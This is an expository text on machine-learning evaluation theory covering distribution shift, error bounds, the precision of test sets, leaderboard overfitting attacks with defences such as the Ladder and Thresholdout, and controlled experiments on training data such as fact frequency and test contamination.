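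Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features to the description of each case never raises the long-run effective share of the sample and often lowers it. If ten independent yes-or-no features all shifted from 90/10 to 50/50, the effective share would be $0.36^{10}$, and a million examples would count as about 37. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting, which helps only if the discarded features don't matter to the answer. For example, if a faint shadow means something different in intensive care patients, developers who discard the intensive care feature turn a covariate shift into a concept shift that weighting on the remaining features cannot correct.

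Weighting fails completely for inputs that the training source never produces. Suppose newborns make up 20% of the target and none of the source, while outpatients and intensive-care patients each make up 40% of the target. The two groups with data contribute $0.4\times5\%+0.4\times30\%=14\%$ to the target error. Newborns add a fifth of their own error rate, which is unknown, so the total could be anywhere from 14% to 34%. A newborn's weight would be $0.2/0$, but the source has no newborns to weight. The weighted sum therefore comes to 14%, as if the classifier made no mistakes on newborns. One warning sign is that the weights of the source examples now average 0.8 instead of 1.

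The classifier will still output an answer for every newborn. Federici and colleagues note that nothing guarantees those answers are correct unless the model has a suitable inductive bias, such as an assumption that pneumonia looks much the same at every age.

### A bound that allows the answers to change

Importance weighting relies on $P(y\mid x)$ staying the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no classifiers that does not. For every model $f$ in a set of candidates $H$,

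$$R_D(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,D)+\lambda$$

The first term is the familiar source error. The second, the divergence term, measures how much the inputs differ, but only in ways that matter to the candidate models. Take any two candidates and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs:

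$$\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,D)=\sup_{f,f'\in H}\Big|\Pr_P[f(X)\neq f'(X)]-\Pr_D[f(X)\neq f'(X)]\Big|$$

If the other hospitals print their names in a corner of the image that no candidate uses, this adds nothing to the divergence.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single candidate achieves on source and target together:

$$\lambda=\min_{f'\in H}\,[R_P(f')+R_D(f')]$$

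It is large if no candidate can do well in both places, for example because the same shadow means pneumonia in one district and tuberculosis in another.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the candidate with the lowest combined error. Wherever $f$ is wrong on the target, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_D(f)$ is at most $R_D(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(f)+R_P(f^*)$ of the time. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

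Suppose the X-ray classifier has a source error of 6%, half the divergence is 5 percentage points, and the best joint candidate errs on 3% of source X-rays and 4% of target X-rays. The bound is then $6+5+(3+4)=18\%$, compared with the true error of 12.4%.

Developers can estimate the source error from held-out source examples. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart the source and target are. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as the source. More distant sources led to higher errors on clothing reviews, as the theory suggests. The bound's numerical value was uninformative, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.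 A valid bound also needs an upper limit on the divergence, and their estimate gives only a lower limit.

Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, because it includes an error rate on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of this data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. They treat $\lambda$ as negligible for reviews, which is reasonable because words of praise mostly mean the same for books and frying pans. The assumption is much riskier for X-rays from a district with tuberculosis.

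A few target labels can be more useful than a large amount of source data. Using values chosen to resemble the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that a developer who minimises their bound should ignore the source data once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, even if the source data is unlimited. Source data at a fixed distance from the target can reduce the error only to a certain level, and with that many target examples, training on them alone does better.

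### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

Two possible targets, $D_1$ and $D_2$, show why developers need labels. Both have exactly the same inputs as the source, so $D_1(x)=D_2(x)=P(x)$, and every answer is yes ($y=1$) or no:

$$\begin{aligned}D_1(y=1\mid x)&=P(y=1\mid x), &\text{so } R_{D_1}(f)&=R_P(f)\\ D_2(y=1\mid x)&=1-P(y=1\mid x), &\text{so } R_{D_2}(f)&=1-R_P(f)\end{aligned}$$

A classifier with a 6% error rate at the source has a 6% error rate on one target and 94% on the other, where the answers are reversed, and no number of unlabelled X-rays can distinguish the two targets. A complete reversal is unrealistic, but the same argument applies if the answers change for only one kind of shadow. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a larger unlabelled sample gives a more precise estimate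 of the mix of inputs but does not reduce uncertainty about the labels.

A visible change in the inputs is also ambiguous. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same unlabelled data can fit either covariate shift or label shift, with different error rates. In the shadow example, suppose a classifier reports pneumonia whenever it finds the shadow, and the share of X-rays with the shadow rises from 17% to 31%. If an outbreak caused the rise, this is label shift and the classifier's error rate is 13%. If clinics have started referring patients because they have the shadow, it is covariate shift and the error rate is about 18%. To tell which error rate applies, someone has to know why the shadow became more common or check some of the diagnoses.

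Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for estimating accuracy without target labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of target inputs below that threshold is then the estimated target error. In tests on image and text data sets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Many shifts in practice are evidently milder than the worst case. But the method assumes that a given confidence level indicates correctness as reliably on target data as on source data. It must fail under some shifts, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, and so must every other method that uses no target labels.

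### When mismatched training data are better

The differences between training and target data discussed so far have only caused errors, so it usually makes sense to train on the kind of data the model will be tested on. But training on different data is sometimes better, even when developers can get as much target data as they like.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, give the example of a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Suppose the error rate on each topic is 1 divided by the hours spent on it. Studying in the exam's proportions gives an overall error rate of $0.9/90+0.1/10=2.0\%$. Spending 75 hours on European history and 25 on Chinese history gives $0.9/75+0.1/25=1.6\%$, a fifth less. The tenth hour on Chinese history lowers the overall error rate more than the ninetieth hour on European history,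 even though the exam has fewer questions on China.

Such gains can occur even with a good learning method. Suppose each test question is about one of two arbitrary facts, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a model retains every fact it has seen once. If ten training examples are drawn at random with those same probabilities, the expected error is 3.5%, almost all of it from cases in which the rarer fact never appears. If both facts are equally likely to be drawn, the expected error is 0.1%. No algorithm could eliminate this difference, because neither fact can be inferred from the other.

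In both of these cases, matched data would do as well if there were enough of it. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that sometimes no practical amount is enough. The result concerns Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each string of bits. For some families of these functions and some test distributions, an efficient algorithm can learn only from examples drawn from a different distribution than the test distribution.

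The theorem assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). It also assumes that the learner is efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially in the length of the string and the accuracy required. The theorem compares the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution, so a badly chosen algorithm cannot explain the result.

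The theorem concerns strings of increasing length, but 100-bit strings illustrate the construction. Each function has a secret 100-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it the answers look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm. Pérez-Guijarro changes the answers at 100 of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs so that each gives one bit of the key. The test draws all inputs with equal probability. If the training examples are drawn the same way, each has a chance of about $8\times10^{-29}$ of being one of the 100 special inputs, so the learner almost certainly never sees one and does hardly better than chance. A learner trained only on the special inputs needs about 520 examples, on average, to see them all, and it can then use the key to answer every input correctly.

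The obstacle is computation, not missing information. There are only $2^{100}$ keys, so by the formula for finite sets of models, a learner with unlimited time could try every key and get within 5 percentage points of perfect accuracy using about 14,600 matched examples.

Pérez-Guijarro concedes that the construction depends on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, come closer to a natural case. They study parity functions, whose answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are switched on. Computer scientists believe that finding these relevant bits is intractable when the bits are random and a few labels are wrong. The relevant bits are easier to find when nearly all bits have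 the same value, because an unusual value in a relevant bit then usually flips the answer, while one in an irrelevant bit does not. The team trained a small neural network on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits. After a million training steps, it had learned to handle random strings when half of its training strings were random and half were heavily biased, but not when it was trained on either kind alone.

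These results show that training on data that matches the target is a sensible default, but not always the best choice. To do better, developers have to know more about the task, such as how quickly errors fall in each group or which examples are most informative. The exceptions also assume that the training labels are correct for the target (no concept shift), which developers can't be sure of when they borrow data from another hospital.

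None of this is a reason to change the mix of cases in the test. Suppose one student studied in 90/10 proportions and another in 75/25. If each took a practice test in the same proportions as their own studying, both would have an error rate of exactly 2.0%. Only a test in the exam's proportions would show that one is better prepared.

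## How precisely a hidden test set can measure true error

A hidden test set gives only an estimate of a model's true error, even if it is a random sample from the target distribution and has a perfect answer key. The margin of error is easy to calculate if the test is used once. But developers who use it repeatedly can fit their models to it without seeing any of the questions, and then that calculation no longer holds.

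### The margin for one model

Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave the amount of training data needed to choose among many models, also gives the margin for a test score. If the developers finished the model without any information about the test, its error rate on $n$ questions differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$:

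$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\approx\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}$$

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is ±1.4 percentage points, and with 113 it is ±12.8. A model that gets 30% of 113 questions wrong could therefore have a true error from about 17% to 43%. Reducing the margin to ±1 point takes about 18,400 questions.

This formula does not depend on the model's size. The vacuous bound for a small neural network had to hold for every network that training might have produced, but a test only has to measure the one it did produce, so 1,000 held-out X-rays are enough to estimate its true error to within ±4.3 percentage points.

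Even that is cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a true error near 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error instead. For questions scored as right or wrong, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the measured error rate and $n$ is the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. For the X-ray classifier, with 60 errors on 1,000 images, the margin is ±1.5 percentage points. This calculation uses an approximation that is good only for fairly large tests.

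Both margins assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the real margins are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

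### Comparing two models on the same questions

Developers often care less about a model's true error than about which of two models is better. A test usually answers that more precisely, provided both models take the same one. If the test happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores suffer, and most of the effect cancels out in the difference. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

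$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on individual questions. It is positive if the two models tend to find the same questions hard.

Suppose a new version of the X-ray classifier makes 45 errors on 1,000 X-rays, while the old version made 60. If the two versions classified different sets of 1,000 X-rays, the margin of error on this 1.5-point difference would be ±2.0 points, and the new version might be no better. Now suppose they classified the same 1,000 X-rays. Both versions get 40 wrong, the old version alone gets another 20 wrong, and the new version alone gets another 5 wrong. The margin is then ±1.0 point, so the improvement is probably real.

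Language models add another source of chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If the comparison ignores that both models answered the same questions, two models with accuracies near 50% have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's results over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems.

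### Comparing many models

The more models developers test, the more likely it is that at least one gets a misleading score. If they choose $k$ models before seeing any scores, adding up the separate chances, as in the bound for candidate models, gives a margin that covers all of them at once:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is ±1.4 points when testing one model, ±2.3 for 1,000 models, and still only ±3.0 for a million. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models in practice are often similar and make many of the same mistakes, which further reduces the risk from reusing a test set.

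A small test measures true error much less precisely. The ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The margin for 10,000 models on 100 tasks is ±25 points. Even that margin assumes that nobody used an early score to decide what to submit next, which is unlikely in a competition.

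### How scores reveal the answers

A developer who changes a model after seeing its test score has used information about the test. Suppose a hidden key holds yes-or-no answers for 1,000 X-rays, and a developer can submit lists of answers and see their exact scores. The developer submits any list, then changes one answer at a time. The score rises if the new answer is correct and falls if the old one was. After 1,001 submissions, the developer knows the whole key and can get a perfect score without looking at the X-rays.

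When developers choose models in response to earlier scores, $k$ in the formula must count every model they might have tested if the scores had been different, not only the models they did test. A score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so 1,000 scores can form about $10^{4000}$ different sequences, and each could lead to a different next model. Covering all of these models requires a margin of ±68 points, compared with ±2.3 points for 1,000 models chosen in advance.

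Developers can create this problem without retraining a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that search for a language model's best prompt by trying candidates on benchmark questions. If developers then report the winning prompt's score on those same questions, it is likely to be too high.

### The majority-vote attack

The ±68 points are only an upper limit, and real errors might be far smaller. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that they can nevertheless be large, with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task and changes course only once. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker

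1. submits $k$ lists of random answers,
2. keeps the lists that score at least 50%,
3. builds a final list by taking, for each question, the majority answer among the lists kept.

Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. A random list gets about 2,000 of these 4,000 right, give or take 32. The lists the attacker keeps average about 2,025, or 50.6%, and a majority vote amplifies this small advantage. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps about 500, the final list should get about 61% of the 4,000 public answers right. On the other 8,000 it should still get 50%, because the public scores contained no information about them.

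The margin for 1,000 models chosen in advance would be ±3.6 points on this test set, but the final list's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by 11 points. Blum and Hardt prove that this excess grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. For models chosen in advance, the margin grows only with $\sqrt{\log k}$.

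Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounds its scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't prevent the attack, which works as long as the rounding error is below about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 points in this example. Limiting the number of submissions helps more. Kaggle also ranks the final entries on a separate private part of the test, so a competitor using this attack would climb the public leaderboard but not win the prize.

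Tests with more possible answers per question are harder to attack. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with $m$ possible answers per question, no attack can gain more than about the larger of $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ and $k/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout, mentioned earlier as a remedy for adaptive reuse, limits what each reply reveals about the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed one version, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the held-out set. The developers have full access to the training set. When they ask about a model, the algorithm

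1. computes the model's accuracy on both the training set and the held-out set,
2. returns the training accuracy if the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points,
3. otherwise returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget,
4. stops answering once the budget reaches zero.

The threshold also contains random noise. A reply in step 2 reveals only that the model has not noticeably overfitted the training set. A reply in step 3 reveals more, but the noise hides the contribution of any single example.

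The proof uses differential privacy, a concept from research on confidential data. It requires that replacing any one held-out example barely changes the probability of any set of replies. Anything the developers produce from the replies, including their models, has the same property. A model that hardly depends on any single held-out example cannot have memorised the held-out answers, so its accuracy on them stays close to its true accuracy.

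Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the algorithm can answer may grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of the set's size. But to answer 1,000 questions within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability, their theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one overfitted model. They say the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones in their experiments.

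Those experiments show how an honest analyst can make the same mistake as an attacker. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features. The features were random noise and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. When the analyst accessed the held-out set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the features were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier using Thresholdout.

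### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm takes advantage of this. It stores the lowest error rate published so far and a step size $\eta$. If a new submission's error rate is lower than the stored one by more than $\eta$, the Ladder rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes the stored rate again, so the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

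An error rate can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. With a step of 5 points and 1,000 submissions, the replies can form at most about $10^{108}$ different sequences instead of $10^{4000}$. On a test with 10,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's theorem then guarantees the best score to within about 16 points, including the step. This is much better than 68 points but still far from the 2.3 points for models chosen in advance. A smaller step makes the rounding finer but allows more improvements, so more information leaks. With the best step size, the error in the best score shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

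The Ladder did better in simulations than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error in a question-by-question comparison with the previous best. They also adapted the majority-vote attack to target this version. The error in the published score was no larger than expected for the best of $k$ random lists, because each new record is harder to beat by luck than the last. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, so it did not seem to hide much real progress. But competitors can weaken it by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

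Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the test's reply to a single bit, which reveals whether a model beat the previous best but not its score. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most 7 new records, this guarantees that the first record score is within 2.4 points of the true score and the seventh within 4.7. In experiments on eight data sets, AI agents that develop machine-learning models did at least as well with one-bit replies as with full scores.

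These results may help explain why replications with fresh test questions have found less damage from reusing test sets than the worst-case theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements on the best result are in effect already using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues report that a successful approach is often simple to describe. A new agent could largely reproduce the original agent's results from a summary of 32 tokens (words or word fragments), which is too short to hold much information about the hidden test.

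### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder requires a single ranking. Many language-model benchmarks report separate results for mathematics, coding and other tasks, and users weight them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how large a hidden test must be for the leaderboard to give the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

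Suppose three models arrive in turn and are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% on both, and the third 90% and 10%. If the tasks are weighted equally, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 40% rather than 50%. For a user who cares only about the second task, the third model is best, with an error of 10%. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that supports all weightings has to reveal something about each.

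Allouah and Duchi prove that the longest possible series of such records, each set by a fixed margin, grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with $\log k$, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of $\log k$, all $k$ submissions can set records, and the required test size grows with $\sqrt k$. An increase from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by about 32. These rates apply to the worst case at a fixed level of accuracy and confidence.

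Even if users see only the name of the best model, the required test size still grows as $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Restricting users to ranking models by one criterion at a time, without blending criteria, helps because the requirement then reaches $\sqrt k$ only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder, which records a model's results, with added noise, only if they are a clear improvement under some weighting of the criteria. With few criteria, the test size it requires grows only slowly with the number of submissions.

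They then simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each benchmark they picked two existing models that tend to fail on different questions. A submission was a "router", a random rule that decides which of the two models answers each question. The attacker submitted 2,048 entries on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and built the last one by majority vote among the routers that the feedback favoured. They simulated two kinds of leaderboard. One published only new records in the overall score. The other published a router's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

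| | Task-by-task feedback | Single-score feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between published and held-out best score | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Trials with a false winner | 95% | 49% |

Both rows are averages over the four benchmarks, with 250 trials on each. The gap for each benchmark is the 90th percentile, so nine in ten trials had a smaller gap. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

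Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions, and the Hoeffding margin for a single model on a test that size is ±9.5 points. Comparing the two kinds of feedback gives better evidence, because the attacker submitted the same random routers under both. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the false-winner rate was 99% with task-by-task feedback and under 1% with single scores. The leaderboard there showed the results of almost 13,000 random routers on average with task-by-task feedback, and of almost none with single scores. On LiveBench, the false-winner rates were much closer, at 88% and 76%.

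Allouah and Duchi caution that their attacks demonstrate a vulnerability but do not show how often ordinary development encounters it. Developers rarely submit thousands of random combinations of two models, and they make most changes for reasons other than the last score. But Allouah and Duchi note that high commercial stakes give developers an incentive to game language-model rankings. Finding out how much this matters in practice would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking whether the improvements persist on fresh questions.

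## Experiments that change what the training data contain

A finished model's errors are hard to trace to particular gaps in its training data. Facts that are rare on the web also tend to be obscure, recent or written about in few languages, and any of these could be why a model gets them wrong. Researchers can isolate the cause by building the training set themselves and changing one thing at a time. Each version of the training set needs its own training run, so most of these experiments use small models.

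### Facts that appear only once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's prediction that hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 statements of its own. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated, so that nearly every fact appeared only once in some training sets and many times in others. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

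The theorem allows a hallucination rate well below the singleton rate if the model is badly calibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. At the highest singleton rate, the bound holds only if miscalibration is at least about 0.45. The design also changes the number of different facts as well as their rarity. A set of 10,000 statements in which every fact appears at least twice can contain at most 5,000 different facts, so the models with low singleton rates had less to learn.

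Miao and Kearns then further trained four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer singletons again produced fewer falsehoods. To test the role of calibration, they held the singleton rate at about 28% and repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for a particular person's details hardly changed, so it had not learned many more facts. It probably just repeated the facts it was most confident about more often. In the GPT-2 models, repetition late in training made hallucination worse, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%, a difference the theorem does not explain.

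### How often a fact has to appear

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data, but models also fail on facts they have seen. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured how many times a fact must appear before a model learns it. Lu and Zhang invented 20,000 people and divided them evenly into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in a training text of a billion tokens, most of it from web pages. They trained a model with about 42 million parameters from scratch, then gave it the start of a sentence about a person's birth city, employer or other attribute and checked how it continued. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 appearances.

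Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a slower rise in a model with 360 million parameters. They wrote each of 2,048 invented facts into hundreds of differently worded documents, then tested the model with new multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply until a fact had appeared about 300 times and levelled off near 1,000. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lu and Zhang's prompts reused a sentence pattern from the training text and Gaber and colleagues' questions did not. The number of appearances needed probably varies from case to case.

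Both models are tiny by current standards. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model, which learned often-repeated facts but not those that appeared once. For models in use, the evidence is observational. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references, and found that recall improved with model size and with how common the topic was in the training data. These two factors explained 60% of the variance in recall among 16 of the models. Common topics differ from obscure ones in other ways, so this result alone cannot show that frequency is the cause, but it agrees with the controlled experiments. It also suggests that larger models need fewer appearances of a fact to learn it.

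When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic, each appearance of a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much as an appearance in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. A fact can therefore be common in the training data and still be effectively missing for people who ask about it in another language.

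A held-out test can easily fail to reveal such gaps. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary training with a method that saves computing resources by rounding numbers to 4 bits in most calculations. With the web text, 4-bit training needed 1.52 times as many appearances to reach the same recall, but its loss on held-out web pages was only about 2% higher. Those pages contained none of the invented people, so the small difference in loss is partly a result of testing on the wrong material.

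But the same thing happened when the training and test text consisted entirely of biographies, in the same proportions. The cheaper method needed 1.32 times as many appearances, yet its average loss was only 0.5% higher. People who appeared 256 times accounted for half of the facts in the test text, and both models had learned those facts well. For facts that had appeared one to four times, the loss on the words that state the fact rose by 0.67 to 0.85 nats (the unit of this loss), compared with at most 0.07 for facts that had appeared 32 times or more. The average was correct because most of the test was about people whose facts the models had learned. Lu and Zhang could find the damage only by scoring the rare facts separately.

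### Wrong labels for one kind of image

The training text in these experiments was incomplete but true, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied what happens when some labels are wrong. They took 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and labelled each one as either "animal" or "object". They then changed each cat's label to "object" with 30% probability. Cats make up a tenth of the collection, so about 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a neural network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

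The network classified about 30% of new cats as objects, even though the training errors were few and no label mentioned cats. Its classification of other animals was largely unaffected. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this result for a much simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The image most similar to a new cat is usually another cat, and 30% of the training cats have the wrong label. The researchers suspect that neural networks do something similar.

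The network would have done better to label every cat an animal, as 70% of the cat labels did. Instead, its answers were closer to random guesses made in the proportions of the training labels. On a correctly labelled test, these errors would lower overall accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so overall accuracy alone would barely show that almost a third of cats were misclassified.

If the answer key had the same fault, the scores would be even harder to interpret. Suppose the key also lists 30% of cats as objects, independently of the network's mistakes. The network's measured error rate on cats would then be $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$, although its true error rate is only 30%. A model that correctly calls every cat an animal would have a measured error rate of 30%.

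It is unclear how far this 2020 result applies to large language models, because it depends on the network fitting every training label exactly, and language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times. Models learn little from a few appearances of a fact, so a single false statement would probably have little effect. A falsehood repeated in many documents could have more. If 30% of the documents that mention a fact get it wrong, a calibrated language model should give the wrong version about 30% of the time when it samples its answers at random, and never when it always gives the most likely answer. This is a prediction from theory, which neither Lu and Zhang nor Gaber and colleagues tested, because their invented facts did not contradict one another.

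### Changing only the random seed

Models trained on identical data can also differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of model several times on the same examples, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the model's starting weights. The models scored nearly equally on held-out data from the training source. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which measured accuracy on particular subgroups, on data altered in a specific way, or on pairs of inputs that differed in one detail.

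D'Amour and colleagues ran this protocol on production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records. In every application, models that performed equally well on the held-out test behaved differently on the stress tests. They call this underspecification, meaning that many models do equally well on the training data and the held-out test, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary.

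A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to recognise birds, and every bird in the training data is in a natural setting while every other picture shows a city. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the picture contains a bird's shape and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the background is natural and 0 if not. Consider the models

$$f_w(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

where an output above 0.5 means "bird". In the training data $x_1=x_2$, so the output is always correct, whatever the value of $w$. A held-out test from the same source gives every one of these models a perfect score. For a bird on a city street, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so the output is $w$. Models with $w$ above 0.5 get it right and the others get it wrong. If the random seed determines $w$, it also determines whether the model can recognise birds in cities.

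The variation between seeds is evidence that failures on new data have more than one cause. Before this work, a common explanation was that the training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks, which surgeons had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The marks carried information that the image of the lesion may not have contained, so a model had to use them to get the best score. If this were the only kind of cause, identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

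*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) partly supports these findings for large language models. It tracked how models learn to compare two entities. The models first relied on how frequent the entities were, then on their position in the question. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never stopped relying on position. A model with 13 billion parameters switched to a correct method after about a trillion training tokens, and one with 32 billion did so after about 400 billion. The study compared models of different sizes, so it does not show whether large models that differ only in their seed would diverge as the 2020 models did.

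### Test questions added on purpose

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how a model's score changes with the number of copies of a test in its training data. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to ordinary web text, and trained a separate model for each combination of copy count and model size. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and had to write full solutions.

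With up to 10 copies of the test problems in the training data, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. Either change reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.04%, as low as without contamination. The models had memorised solutions rather than learned to solve the problems.

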